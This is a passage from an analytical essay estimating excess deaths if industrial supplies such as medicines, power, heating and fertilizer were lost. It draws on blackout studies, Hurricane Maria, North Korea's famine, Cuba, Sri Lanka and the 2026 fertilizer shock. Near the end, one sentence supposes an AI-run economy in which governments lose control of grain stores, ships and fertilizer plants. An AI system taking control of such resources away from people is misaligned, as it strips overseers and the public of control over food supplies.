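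The effect of losing antibiotics is harder to estimate. The economists Seema Jayachandran, Adriana Lleras-Muney and Kimberly Smith found that sulfa drugs, the first widely used antibacterials, lowered total US mortality by 2 to 3% after 1937. The same percentage of today's 62 million annual deaths would be 1 to 2 million more deaths a year. The toll would probably be higher, because modern antibiotics work better than sulfa drugs and hungry, crowded people catch more infections. Vaccines have saved about 3 million lives a year over the past half century. Without them, deaths would rise gradually as unvaccinated children were born, since people who are already immune would mostly stay immune.

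These add up to very roughly 10 million extra deaths a year once all the effects have built up. In the total-loss case, hunger or dirty water would kill some of these people first.

### How insulin reaches a patient

Manufacturers make insulin by growing bacteria or baker's yeast, modified to carry the human insulin gene, in large steel tanks. The microbes need sugar, usually from corn, and nitrogen, usually from ammonia, along with phosphate, filtered air and a steady temperature.

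When bacteria are used to make insulin, the protein collects in solid clumps inside the cells. Workers break the cells open and dissolve the clumps in a strong solution of urea or a similar chemical, then dilute the solution so the protein can fold into its proper shape. Enzymes cut out a section that isn't part of finished insulin. The liquid then runs through columns of fine beads that separate the insulin from impurities.

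Acetonitrile, a common solvent for that last step, is a by-product of making acrylonitrile, the raw material for acrylic fiber and nitrile rubber. When people bought fewer cars and carpets in the 2008 recession, demand for those materials fell, and drug companies and laboratories around the world ran short of acetonitrile.

The factory crystallizes the insulin with zinc, dissolves it in sterile water with a preservative made from oil or coal, and seals the solution in glass vials with rubber stoppers. Trucks and warehouses keep the vials between 2 and 8 °C until they reach a pharmacy. Once a patient starts a vial, it keeps for about four weeks at room temperature. The patient also needs needles, and test strips to judge the dose.

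A typical insulin dose of 40 units a day is 1.4 milligrams, or half a gram a year, so all 9.5 million people with type 1 diabetes need only about 5 tonnes of pure insulin a year. High energy prices alone would hardly affect the supply, but it would be in danger if a few specialized factories closed, because Novo Nordisk, Eli Lilly and Sanofi sell roughly 90% of the world's insulin.

Even simple products can come from very few places. Intravenous fluid is mostly salt or sugar in sterile water, yet in 2024 one factory in North Carolina made about 60% of the supply used in American hospitals. When Hurricane Helene flooded the factory that September, hospitals across the country postponed operations.

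People could make some insulin without these factories. Until the 1980s it came from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. A kilogram took about 8 tonnes of glands from about 50,000 animals, so a year's supply for one patient took about 26 animals. During the Second World War, Eva Saxl and her husband were refugees in Japanese-occupied Shanghai. She had diabetes, and they used a medical textbook and a borrowed laboratory to extract insulin from water buffalo pancreases. They tested it on rabbits and kept a few hundred people alive. They still needed alcohol, acid and glassware. In the total-loss case, people would also soon slaughter most of the pigs.

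Growing the mold that makes penicillin is easier than producing useful amounts of the drug. In 1941, researchers in Oxford grew the mold in bedpans and similar containers. They had so little penicillin that they recovered it from their first patient's urine and reused it, and he died after it ran out. Making enough for a country took large stirred tanks and several years of work on better strains. China now makes most of the world's penicillin ingredients.

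One form of dialysis needs no electricity. Patients run sterile fluid into the abdomen and drain it out several times a day. Some hospitals in poor countries have mixed the fluid themselves, but each patient needs about 8 liters a day, and a mistake in sterilizing it can cause a fatal infection. Only 5% of the European patients in the registry use this method.

### Counting deaths in blackouts

Past blackouts show how many people die when medical care is temporarily disrupted. Official counts usually include only deaths that a doctor or coroner has linked to the blackout, so researchers also estimate excess deaths.

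The best-known study is of New York, which lost power on the afternoon of August 14, 2003, for up to about a day. Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights out*, fitted a model to the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005, which in simplified form is:

ln(expected deaths) = b · blackout + weather + day of the week + season + long-term trend

Here "blackout" is 1 on August 14 and 15, 2003, and 0 on every other day. For deaths from disease, b was about 0.22, and e^0.22 is 1.25, so these deaths rose by 25% (plausible range 12 to 41%). Accidental deaths rose by 122%. Together, these increases amounted to about 90 extra deaths. Death rates stayed slightly high for the rest of August, which suggests that the blackout didn't just kill people who would have died a few days later anyway. The model adjusted for weather, but temperatures had been in the 90s Fahrenheit, and losing air conditioning on a hot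 day is one of the effects of a blackout. In *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout*, Prezant, Clair and colleagues found a jump in emergency calls and hospital visits, partly because people's breathing equipment had failed.

Texas had a longer and colder blackout in February 2021. The state's final count was 246 deaths, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Of these, 161 were from hypothermia, 19 from carbon monoxide, and 25 from existing illnesses that got worse, for example because people missed dialysis or ran out of oxygen. BuzzFeed News (2021) estimated 702 excess deaths in the week ending February 20, with a range of 426 to 978, by comparing deaths from causes other than COVID-19 with the number expected from weekly deaths in 2015 to 2019. Deaths from heart disease stood out, and a coroner has little reason to connect a heart attack with a power cut. The estimate also includes deaths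 that the cold would have caused even with the power on.

The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025, lasted about ten hours in mild weather. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a range of 28 to 300. Women over 84 accounted for more than half of these excess deaths. Over the full week the estimate fell to 72, with a range from 202 fewer deaths than expected to 319 more, so some of those who died may already have been very close to death. The study found no clear increase in deaths in Portugal.

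Even the Spanish increase could be chance. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) gave a similar estimate of 147 excess deaths, but with a range that included zero. Of 162 three-day periods in the same weeks of five other years, 11 had a larger excess. The blackout also cut off the computer system that Spain uses to monitor deaths, so nobody could have seen an increase for several days.

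### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

The best evidence on a long blackout comes from Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria struck on September 20, 2017. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) found that households went without electricity for an average of 84 days between the storm and the end of the year. About 14% of households couldn't get medicines, and nearly 10% had trouble with breathing equipment that needed power.

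The government counted 64 deaths. The island's forensic institute had to confirm each one, which meant bringing the body to San Juan or sending an examiner out over damaged roads. Death certificates often didn't mention the storm when someone died of an untreated illness.

Kishore and colleagues instead surveyed 3,299 households about deaths among their 9,522 members. They counted 38 deaths in the 102 days after the storm, a yearly rate of 14.3 per 1,000, compared with about 8.8 in the same months of 2016. They scaled the difference up to the whole island and estimated 4,645 excess deaths. At the 2016 rate, about 23 people in the sample would have died anyway, so the estimate depends on about 15 additional deaths, which is why its range is so wide, from 793 to 8,498.

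The survey data also gave a death rate of 2.6 per 1,000 before the storm, according to Kane's *Detailed Discussion*, while official records show 8.3. Some respondents may have misremembered earlier deaths as happening after the hurricane, which would make the survey's estimate too high. But the survey missed people who lived alone and died, because nobody was left to answer questions, and this would make the estimate too low.

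*Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg et al., 2018) used registered deaths to estimate 2,975 excess deaths through February 2018, with a range of 2,658 to 3,290. This estimate allows for the many people who had left the island, since a smaller population should have had fewer deaths. Assuming that the population had followed census estimates gave an excess of 1,191. The government, which had commissioned the work, adopted 2,975 as the official toll. It is the best of these figures because it comes from a nearly complete record of deaths and accounts for the people who left.

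| Blackout | Typical length | Excess deaths | Per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | 10 hours | 167 in three days | 3 |
| New York, 2003 | Up to about a day | 90 | 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | Hours to several days | 702 in a week | 24 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | Months | 2,975 in six months | 900 |

The causes of death in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria are consistent with a failure of medical care. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) compared the six months after the storm with the same months a year earlier. The risk of dying of heart disease rose by 18%, of diabetes by 15% and of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, by 43%. Cancer deaths didn't rise, probably because a few months of missed treatment rarely changes when a cancer patient dies.

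### Why blackouts understate a permanent loss

Applying Puerto Rico's death rate to the whole world would give about 7.5 million deaths. That is fewer than the number of people with type 1 diabetes, nearly all of whom would die if insulin production stopped for good. Factories elsewhere were still running and ships and planes brought supplies, so Puerto Ricans still had insulin, though some struggled to get it or keep it cold.

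Puerto Rico had several thousand dialysis patients when Hurricane Maria struck in September 2017, but deaths from end-stage kidney disease rose by only 66 over the next six months. Clinics ran on generators with fuel from the mainland, and some patients flew out for treatment. Without outside help, most of those who stayed would have died by mid-October.

Short blackouts also cause some deaths that would become less common if the power stayed off. Four of the eight deaths officially reported in Spain and Portugal involved carbon monoxide or fire, as people improvised light and power. Most survivors would learn to handle candles and stoves, and generators would run out of fuel. Multiplying one day's deaths by 365 would therefore misestimate both the number and the causes of deaths in a year without power.

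Losing power can quickly harm frail people, even in nursing homes where staff keep working. After Hurricane Irma in 2017, residents of Florida nursing homes that lost power were about 25% more likely to die within a week than residents of homes that kept it, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*. They were about 10% more likely to die within 30 days.

Abdelkhaliq and colleagues include health and heating among the needs that people could meet for nearly everyone without industry, at least in the short and medium term. That is defensible for the world's population as a whole, since 14 million people are less than 0.2% of it, but it is false for patients on dialysis or ventilators. It would hold for people with diabetes only while insulin stocks lasted or someone could make more locally.

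### Winter heating

Perhaps 1.5 billion people live in places with cold winters and heat their homes with gas, electricity or hot water piped from a central plant. Most gas boilers need electricity for their pumps and controls, so a power cut leaves many homes cold even when the gas flows.

Cold already contributes to about 4.6 million deaths a year, according to an international study published in 2021. Most of these people die of heart and lung disease on moderately cold days, and few freeze to death. If losing heating doubled cold-related deaths in the places that now depend on it, another 1 to 2 million people might die in an ordinary winter.

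Households could prevent many of those deaths by crowding into one room and heating it with wood. Heating one room might take a tonne of wood each winter, so the 4 million households in a city of ten million would need about 4 million tonnes. That is slightly more than they would burn for cooking in a year. Using the same fire for heating and cooking would save some wood. Burning wood in apartments without chimneys would be dangerous because smoke and carbon monoxide would collect indoors.

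In the gradual case, cold could kill people whose boilers still worked, because they could not afford enough fuel. The economists Janjala Chirakijja, Seema Jayachandran and Pinchuan Ong estimated that cheaper natural gas after the shale boom prevented more than 10,000 deaths a year in the United States, because people could afford to keep their homes warmer. Higher gas prices would reverse that effect.

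## What happened when countries lost fertilizer and fuel

Several countries have lost much of their fertilizer or fuel within a few years, which gives a rough check on the estimates. A famine in North Korea in the 1990s probably killed between 250,000 and 1 million people. Cuba lost a similar share of its imports to the share North Korea lost, at about the same time, and its people went hungry, but there was no mass famine. Sri Lanka lost more than a third of its main rice harvest after banning synthetic fertilizer in 2021, and then bought rice abroad. When the Strait of Hormuz closed in 2026, the world lost a few percent of its nitrogen fertilizer, and grain harvests barely fell.

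### North Korea after 1990

The Soviet Union had sold North Korea oil, coal and machine parts cheaply and on credit. In 1991 it began asking for hard currency, and by 1993 North Korea's imports from Russia had fallen by roughly 90%. China made up part of the loss, but it also wanted cash. North Korea published so few figures that South Korean officials had to estimate most of these. They think crude oil imports fell by more than half between 1990 and 1995, and that electricity generation fell by 39%, from 27.7 terawatt-hours in 1990 to 17 in 1998.

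By the 1990s, North Korea made much of its fertilizer with electricity and coal rather than natural gas. Japanese engineers had built the big plant at Hungnam around 1930 to get hydrogen from water using hydroelectric power. The coal mines needed electricity to pump out water, the power stations needed coal, and the railways that carried the coal were mostly electric. When fuel and spare parts ran short, the mines, power stations and railways declined together. By the mid-1990s, farmers had perhaps a quarter of the fertilizer they had used in 1990, and many tractors and irrigation pumps stood idle.

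Grain production fell from about 4.4 million tonnes in 1991 to 3.5 million in 1997, according to the South Korean estimates. The FAO and the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, put the 1997 harvest at about 2.7 million tonnes. Divided among 22 million people, the two 1997 estimates come to only about 1,200 to 1,500 calories per person a day, before subtracting seed and losses.

Food was already very short in North Korea in 1994, before the bad weather that the government blamed for the famine, and officials were urging people to eat two meals a day in 1991. Floods in the summer of 1995 destroyed crops and grain stores and damaged coal mines and power stations. More floods followed in 1996, and a drought in 1997. The Association for Asian Studies' *North Korea's 1990s Famine in Historical Perspective* treats natural disaster as the trigger and politics as the main cause.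 The floods clearly made the famine worse, so we can't tell from the harvest figures how much of the loss came from the lack of fertilizer and fuel.

City families depended on state rations, which shrank and in many places stopped. By many accounts the northeast, an industrial region with little farmland, lost its grain shipments first. People gathered wild plants, traded in illegal markets and sold their belongings for food, and some crossed into China. The government didn't ask for foreign aid until 1995. About a million tonnes of imported and donated grain a year would have added some 400 calories a day per person, nearly enough to keep everyone alive if it had arrived early and been shared equally.

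### Why the death estimates differ

Goodkind and West (2001) found guesses of the death toll from North Korea's famine ranging from about 200,000 to 3 million or more. They first projected the population using death rates from two sources, but the results contradicted each other. They then used a 1998 survey of malnourished children and death rates by age from China's famine of 1958–61. Assuming hunger had killed North Koreans in a similar pattern, they estimated 600,000 to 1 million excess deaths in the late 1990s. In 2011, they and a colleague lowered this to 500,000–600,000.

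A second census in 2008 allowed a different method. In *Demographic Changes in North Korea (1993-2008)*, Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek (2012) started with the 1993 census population and looked for birth and death rates that would produce the 2008 count. They then calculated how many people would have died without the crisis, and attributed 240,000 to 420,000 deaths to the famine and 600,000 to 850,000 to the whole decline in living conditions from 1993 to 2008. Some of the disagreement is therefore about which deaths to attribute to the famine and which to the poverty that followed.

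The multimillion estimates rely heavily on people who had fled. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University asked North Koreans in China about deaths in their households, and the answers implied that about 43 of every 1,000 people had died each year from 1995 to 1997. The official rate in 1993 was 5.5. Applying the difference to the whole country gives:

(0.043 − 0.0055) × 22 million × 3 years ≈ 2.5 million deaths

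But most of these migrants came from the northeast, where the famine was worst, and people whose relatives had starved had more reason to leave. The Los Angeles Times article *Severe Famine in North Korea Substantiated by Johns Hopkins Study* noted that it was hard to tell whether the migrants' accounts were representative.

| Estimate | Excess deaths | Share of 22 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek, famine only | 240,000–420,000 | 1–2% |
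| Goodkind and West, revised in 2011 | 500,000–600,000 | 2–3% |
| Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek, whole decline to 2008 | 600,000–850,000 | 3–4% |
| Goodkind and West, 2001 | 600,000–1 million | 3–5% |
| Migrants' death rate applied to the whole country | About 2.5 million | 11% |

The census method is the best of these because it covers the whole country, but it depends on a secretive government having counted honestly both times. Babies who were born after the first census and died before the second appear in neither, so their number depends on an assumption about births. People who left without permission are counted as deaths, which overstates the toll. A range of 240,000 to 1 million is reasonable, and the true toll was probably in the lower half.

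### Cuba's Special Period

Cuba had done about 80% of its foreign trade with the Soviet bloc. Between 1989 and 1993 its imports fell by about 75%, and its economy shrank by 35% according to official figures, which probably understate the damage. Russian oil deliveries dropped from 13.3 million tonnes in 1989 to 1.8 million in 1992. Fertilizer imports fell by roughly three-quarters. The Cuban government called this crisis the Special Period.

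Cuba's farm output had fallen 54% by 1994, according to SourceWatch's *Special Period in Time of Peace*. *An Examination of Cuba’s Non-Sugar Agricultural Sector (1959–1990)* (Portuondo Botta, 2026) links the collapse to the loss of imported inputs. Sugar and tobacco suffered most, which spared some of the food Cubans ate but left the country with less to sell for foreign currency.

Cuba's average food supply fell by about a third. One set of figures shows a drop from 2,908 calories a day in the 1980s to 1,863 in 1993, while Surf Wiki's *Special Period* also gives a drop from 3,052 to 2,099. At either low point, many people would have starved if richer households had kept eating as before, but the government rationed food strictly. Cuba Platform's *The Special Period* describes a bread ration of 80 grams a day, blackouts of up to 20 hours, and a halt to gasoline sales to individuals. Cubans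 rode bicycles, and farmers roughly doubled the number of working oxen within the decade.

People lost weight, and more than 50,000 developed nerve damage or failing eyesight, mainly because their diets lacked B vitamins. Yet infant mortality fell from about 11 to 6 per 1,000 births between 1990 and 2000, according to Dunning (2001). Clinics stayed open, and the government gave children and pregnant women extra food.

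Adults fared worse, especially the old. Cuba has no widely accepted estimate of excess deaths, but the death rate among elderly people rose by 20% between 1982 and 1993. About 50,000 elderly Cubans died each year in the early 1990s. If the crisis caused the whole increase, it led to about 8,000 extra deaths in 1993, or less than 0.1% of the population. The true number was probably lower, because the comparison starts years before the crisis. Deaths from diabetes, heart disease and stroke began to fall quickly in about 1996, according to research described by the Woodruff Lab, perhaps because people had become thinner and more active.

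Why Cuba avoided a famine is disputed. Supporters of organic farming credit the vegetable gardens planted in Havana's vacant lots. *How Cubans' Health Improved When Their Economy Collapsed* quotes the founder of one garden as saying, "If we hadn't gone organic, we'd have starved!" The gardens improved people's diets, but vegetables supply few calories. Cuba grows almost no wheat, so even the wheat for the 80-gram bread ration was imported. The country still relied on imports after the worst was over. UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural institute, found that Cuban purchases from American firms, mostly of food, rose from about $4 million in 2001 to $257 million in 2003.

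Rationing and imports did more than gardens to prevent famine in Cuba. The country could pay for some food with money from tourists and relatives abroad, and its warm climate let farmers grow crops all year. In 1994 the government let farmers sell their surplus in open markets, which gave them a reason to grow more. North Korea allowed much less private selling, and its mountains and short growing season made it harder for farmers to replace a failed crop.

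### Sri Lanka's fertilizer ban

Sri Lanka's experience is closer to the nitrogen-only case because its fertilizer shortage began before its fuel shortage. The government effectively banned imports of synthetic fertilizer and pesticides on May 6, 2021. S&P Global reported that the government was running out of foreign currency to pay for the imported fertilizer it gave rice farmers for free, and also cited worries about the effects of farm chemicals. In August, *Reforming Fertilizer Import Policies for Sustainable Intensification of Agricultural Systems* (Weerahewa, Senaratne and Babu, 2021) warned that harvests would fall and the country would spend more on imported food.

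The first harvest after the ban was still good, because farmers were already planting the crop in May and had fertilizer in store. They sowed the next crop, the main one, in September. They harvested a record 766,000 hectares of it, but the yield was 34% lower than a year earlier, according to official figures in the Daily Mirror's *National average rice yield hits nearly 50-year-low in Maha season*. The harvest fell 37%, from 3.06 to 1.93 million tonnes of unmilled rice.

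Other estimates of the loss are higher. A survey by a government research institute found that rice yield per acre fell by 53% (Sri Lanka Ministry of Agriculture, *Research reveals that paddy yield per acre declined by 53%*, 2023). Interviewers questioned farmers months after the harvest, so the farmers may have misremembered it. The FAO estimated that total food production was 40 to 50% lower that season (S&P Global, 2022). The official 34% is the safest figure for rice because it covers the whole country.

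Sri Lanka's rice loss was slightly worse than the 20 to 33% loss estimated earlier for the world's first harvest without synthetic nitrogen. But Sri Lankan farmers had also lost pesticides and other fertilizers, and some still got a little urea. Heavy rain and flooding also leave less spare nitrogen in the soil than a dry wheat field might hold. The comparison suggests that the upper half of the range is more likely than the lower half, at least for tropical rice.

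The government partly lifted the ban in November 2021, about six months after imposing it, and promised farmers 40 billion rupees in compensation. The urea came too late for many fields. The following harvest was also poor, and *Impact of fertiliser ban* (Dullewe, 2024) puts the loss over the two seasons at 1.7 million tonnes. Yields had not fully recovered by the end of 2024, but the ban was not the only cause, because fuel shortages and a national debt crisis had also made farming harder.

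Sri Lanka could absorb the loss because it had grown more rice than it needed. The Daily FT's *The 'manmade agriculture disaster' in Sri Lanka* puts the 2021 harvests at 5.15 million tonnes of unmilled rice, or about 3.3 million tonnes of white rice. People needed about 2.4 million tonnes of white rice, and after the loss there were about 2.2 million. Rice imports rose from 15,770 tonnes in 2020 to 147,091 in 2021, according to Global Press Journal. The Express Tribune reports that by mid-2022 the country had contracted for another 424,000 tonnes.

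There was enough rice in Sri Lanka, but many people couldn't afford it. The currency collapsed and food prices nearly doubled within a year. The WFP estimated that over a quarter of Sri Lankans lacked secure access to food in 2022. There was no famine, and there is no established estimate of excess deaths from the fertilizer ban.

### Fertilizer after the Strait of Hormuz closed

The 2026 shortage affected more countries but took much less fertilizer from most of them. *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites S&P Global estimates that about 29% of traded urea, nearly half of traded sulfur and 21% of traded ammonia normally depend on the Strait of Hormuz. But China and India, the largest urea producers, use most of what they make at home. The Gulf makes only 10 to 12% of the world's urea, according to The National, and its fertilizer exports fell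 by 70 to 75%.

Multiplying these figures suggests that the world lost access to 7 to 9% of its urea. Urea supplies a little over half of the nitrogen in fertilizer, so this is about 4 to 5% of all fertilizer nitrogen. Fertilizer plants that closed elsewhere for lack of gas would raise the loss, perhaps to 10%. On the yield curve used earlier for the nitrogen-only case, a 10% loss lowers the harvest by less than 2%.

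Forecasts in spring were often much gloomier. In April, AsiaOne reported that an industry group in Western Australia expected the state's farmers to plant 14% less wheat, and that analysts expected Brazilian farmers to use less fertilizer. Farmers were in a worse position than in the 2022 price shock, when high grain prices helped them pay for fertilizer. Hebebrand, Glauber and colleagues (2026) also warned about yields in *The Iran war's impacts on global fertilizer markets and food production*. Shawn Arita and Joseph Glauber, in a post later cited by the Food Security Portal, expected only limited effects on grain markets, and their forecast has so far been more accurate.

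Early counts of lost trade were also high. In June, the Deccan Chronicle's *Global Fertiliser Trade Drops 30% Amid Mideast War* (2026) put the drop at 30% in its headline, while the FAO's report that month put it at 20 to 25% early in the year. Customs data from 77 importing countries later showed nitrogen exports only 9% lower in January to June than a year before, according to ABNA's *La crise mondiale des engrais s’aggrave*, an Iranian news agency's summary of IFPRI's work. Exports fell by 63% from Saudi Arabia and 37% from Qatar, but China and the United States sold more. The figures conflict less than they seem to, because the 9% covers only nitrogen and includes two months before the war.

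Prices followed a similar course. Urea cost about $465 a tonne just before the war, $720 in mid-April and $430 in November, according to The National's *Fertiglobe boosts UAE exports to 95% of production* (2026). The World Trade Organization, using a different price series, put the price above $850 in April. IFDC's *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #34* (2026) reported that by October exporters were offering India urea for as little as $352 a tonne. China had just announced more exports, probably 1.5 to 2 million tonnes in each of two rounds. IFDC, which promotes fertilizer use in poor countries, still considered the market fragile.

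Phosphate stayed expensive because of the cost of sulfur. In some plants, sulfur made up around 65% of the cash cost of making the main phosphate fertilizers, compared with 10 to 20% in the past, according to IFDC's *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #27* (2026). Ammonia was scarce in Europe, where it cost about $1,000 a tonne to make in November but sold for $750.

China, Russia, Turkey and Egypt limited fertilizer exports to protect their own farmers, which made the shortage worse elsewhere. Other governments eased it. India subsidized urea to keep it affordable, Ghana gave fertilizer away, Saudi Arabia found another route to ship phosphate to Ethiopia, and the United States suspended some duties on Moroccan phosphate.

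The FAO's latest worldwide count of fertilizer use is for 2024, so it will take time to learn how much less farmers spread. They had reason to cut back, because fertilizer was least affordable between April and June in four major crop markets that the FAO follows, including rice in Southeast Asia. Rural Voice's *FAO Expects Fertilizer Prices to Stay Elevated Through 2026* reports that buying for the next season slowed considerably in Europe and North America. Brazilian farmers switched to a cheaper phosphate fertilizer and imported a record amount of it.

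### Harvests and hunger at the end of 2026

On December 4, the FAO estimated the year's cereal harvest at 3 billion tonnes, 1.7% less than in 2025. That was slightly more than the 2.982 billion it had forecast in June. The harvest would be the second largest ever, after 2025's record, according to WAM's *Global cereal stocks forecast to rise by 17.2 million tonnes in 2027* (2026).

Little of the decline can be traced to fertilizer. Rice production fell 2.5%, which the FAO attributed largely to El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall, and to poor profits for farmers, which were partly due to expensive fertilizer. The FAO also cut its maize estimate by more than 4 million tonnes, mainly because bad weather had reduced yields in Europe and the United States, according to *World food prices extend monthly fall in November* (2026). Cereal production in the poorest food-importing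 countries rose about 2% from the year before.

The effect on the 2027 harvest could be larger, because farmers had already bought or spread much of their fertilizer for 2026 when the strait closed. IFDC's *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #26* (2026) argued in August that farmers were making the decisions that would determine the next harvest. In December the FAO reported that high fertilizer and fuel costs were discouraging major wheat growers outside South Asia from planting more. South African farmers might plant about 10% less maize, though Argentina's crop looked strong. A strong El Niño was also reducing rainfall in some regions, so a poor harvest in 2027 wouldn't by itself show that a lack of fertilizer had caused it.

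The World Food Programme (WFP)'s outlook for 2027, published in November, counted at least 266 million people facing acute hunger, but that figure is for 2025, before the war, according to Qazinform's *UN food agency seeks $12 billion to assist 91 million people*. In June, the WFP had said in *WFP warning becomes a reality for millions* that the conflict was already pushing poor families further into hunger. In November, a UN official coordinating fertilizer shipments warned that up to 45 million people could face acute hunger if farmers missed planting seasons, according to UA.News' *UN official urges Iran and US to allow fertilizer shipments*. There is no estimate yet of deaths from the shock.

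Poor countries could suffer badly even without a worldwide shortage. Sudan's finance minister said food prices there had doubled in six months, though Sudan was also at war. Farmers in Nepal could no longer afford fertilizer. The World Food Programme planned to help 91 million people in 2027, down from 103 million in 2026, because it expected less money, according to allAfrica (2026).

### Why the outcomes differed

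| Case | Inputs lost | Speed | Fall in output | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1990s | About three-quarters of fertilizer, 39% of electricity | Several years | Grain down 21% by 1997, or more | 240,000–1 million |
| Cuba, 1990s | About three-quarters of imported fertilizer, 86% of Russian oil | About three years | Farm output down by about half | Perhaps thousands a year, mostly elderly people |
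| Sri Lanka, 2021–22 | Most synthetic fertilizer, for about six months | Months | Main rice harvest down 37% | No established estimate |
| World, 2026 | Perhaps 5–10% of nitrogen fertilizer | Weeks | Cereals down 1.7%, mostly for other reasons | No estimate yet |

The size of a harvest loss is a poor predictor of deaths. Sri Lanka lost a larger share of its main harvest than North Korea did, if the South Korean figures are right, but its shortage was brief and it began with a surplus. Cuba and North Korea lost similar shares of their fertilizer, yet far more people died in North Korea. Differences in food from abroad and in how governments distributed the available food explain most of the difference in deaths.

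In a worldwide loss of fertilizer and fuel, nobody could get food from abroad on that scale. If every country's cereal harvest fell by 20%, the world would be short of about 600 million tonnes, more than the roughly 508 million tonnes that countries were expected to trade in 2026/27. Stocks of just under a billion tonnes could cover the gap for about a year and a half if their owners released all of them, so a second poor harvest would exhaust them. Exporters would probably keep much of their grain at home. In 2026, several governments restricted fertilizer sales even though the world had lost at most about a tenth of its nitrogen.

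These governments also still had power over supplies. Cuba could ration bread because the state ran the shops, and Sri Lanka could ease its own fertilizer ban after about six months. A government that depended on an AI-run economy might not control the grain stores, ships or fertilizer plants. Its people could then face a shortage like North Korea's even if their leaders wanted to share food as Cuba did.

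## Turning shortages into an estimate of deaths

A worldwide loss of 40% of the food supply could kill anywhere from almost nobody to more than half of humanity, depending mostly on how people share the remaining food. The toll also depends on whether they save seed for the next crop and how many die of disease. Under different assumptions, losing synthetic nitrogen alone could cause anywhere from very few deaths to about 3 billion, and losing all industrial supplies could cause about 100 million to 6.5 billion.

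### How a 40% food loss can kill 60% of people

Suppose 100 people have 3,000 calories of food each per day, about today's world average before household waste. A 40% loss leaves them with 180,000 calories a day, or 1,800 each. A mixed group of adults and children can live on about that much per person if few of them do heavy work. Cubans had about that much in 1993.

| How people share 180,000 calories | Deaths among 100 people |
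|---|---|
| Everyone gets 1,800 | Almost none |
| 40 people keep eating 3,000, 33 get 1,800 and 27 get nothing | 27 |
| 40 people keep eating 3,000 and the other 60 get 1,000 each | Up to 60 |
| 40 people keep eating 3,000 and give the rest to animals or let it spoil | 60 |

If the poorest 60 share the food equally, more of them may die than if 27 got nothing, because nobody can live on 1,000 calories a day for long. The weakest would die first and leave more food for the others, so the number of deaths would probably be between 27 and 60.

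### Food that people can't obtain

The economist Amartya Sen developed the best-known theory of why people starve when others have food. In *Poverty and Famines*, Sen (1981) starts with what a person owns, including the ability to work, and asks what the person could get for it by working, trading, farming or claiming state benefits. He calls this set of possibilities the person's "exchange entitlement". People starve when none of the possibilities includes enough food and nobody gives them any.

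For example, a laborer's daily wage might buy 3 kilograms of rice, just enough for a family of five. If the price of rice quadruples and the wage stays the same, each person gets 150 grams a day. A sharecropper gives the landlord half the crop. If the crop falls from 3 tonnes to 2, the sharecropper's family still has a tonne of rice, slightly less than the 1.1 tonnes it needs for the year. The sharecropper may be no richer than the laborer in an ordinary year, but receives food directly instead of buying it. Barbers and weavers are as exposed to high food prices as the laborer, and they may also lose customers.

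Sen (1981) argues in *Ingredients of Famine Analysis* that famines often happen without any significant fall in food per person. His main example was Bengal in 1943, where two to three million people died. He calculated that Bengal had at least 9% more food per person that year than in 1941, when there was no famine. Critics reply that Bengal was short of food, because little grain remained from 1942 and officials had overestimated the winter rice crop.

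That dispute matters less for a worldwide loss of fertilizer or fuel, because food would certainly be scarce. Sen's theory can still help predict who would die, and it also covers cases where the harvest is good. Sen points out that some people can starve because others get richer and buy more food. Companies that outbid people for farmland or gas could have the same effect. Sen attributes the absence of famine in rich countries to social security, because without it many unemployed people there would have almost nothing to exchange for food.

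### Eating next year's harvest

Hungry people can make the next harvest smaller by eating their seed. A hectare of wheat takes about 150 kilograms of seed and might yield 2 tonnes without industrial supplies. A person who eats 50 kilograms of that seed can live on it for 12 weeks, but a third of the hectare then goes unsown. This reduces the harvest by 667 kilograms, enough grain to feed three people for a year.

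Eating a draft animal can do even more damage. An ox provides about 200 kilograms of meat, enough to feed one person for six or seven months. It can also plow five hectares, and 10 tonnes of grain from those fields would feed about 45 people for a year. The loss would be smaller than that because people could dig some of the land by hand. But a district that ate all its oxen in the first winter could have a worse second year, even if the soil and weather were the same.

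Disease kills many famine victims before they starve. Hunger weakens their resistance to infection, and they crowd into towns or camps with little clean water. In Bengal, deaths peaked in December 1943, while a good rice harvest was coming in, because malaria, cholera and smallpox were spreading among weakened people. An estimate that leaves out deaths after food arrives will be too low.

The effects of flight and violence are harder to estimate. People leaving a city may find food, but they may also carry disease to farming villages. Fighting over a grain store kills people directly and can keep farmers out of their fields during planting. No formula predicts these effects well, so an estimate should list its allowance for violence separately from its figure for hunger.

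### Rules for counting deaths

Deaths from separate shortages can't simply be added together, because each person can die only once. Suppose that, among 100 people, untreated water would kill 10, the food supply could keep only 70 alive, and untreated illness would later kill 5% of the survivors. After the water kills 10 people, hunger kills 20 of the remaining 90, because there is food for 70. Illness then kills three or four of those 70, so about 34 people die in total. Adding the percentages would give 45 deaths. Multiplying the chances of survival (0.90 × 0.70 × 0.95 ≈ 0.60) would give 40, which is still too high because it ignores the food that the 10 early deaths leave for others.

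The estimate therefore has to take the causes of death in chronological order. In the total-loss case, patients who need constant treatment and people in desert cities without water die first. Diarrhea spreads within weeks, hunger kills most of its victims over the following months, and untreated chronic illness kills people over years. Early deaths leave more food for survivors only if it can reach them. If many of the dead are farmers, the next harvest shrinks.

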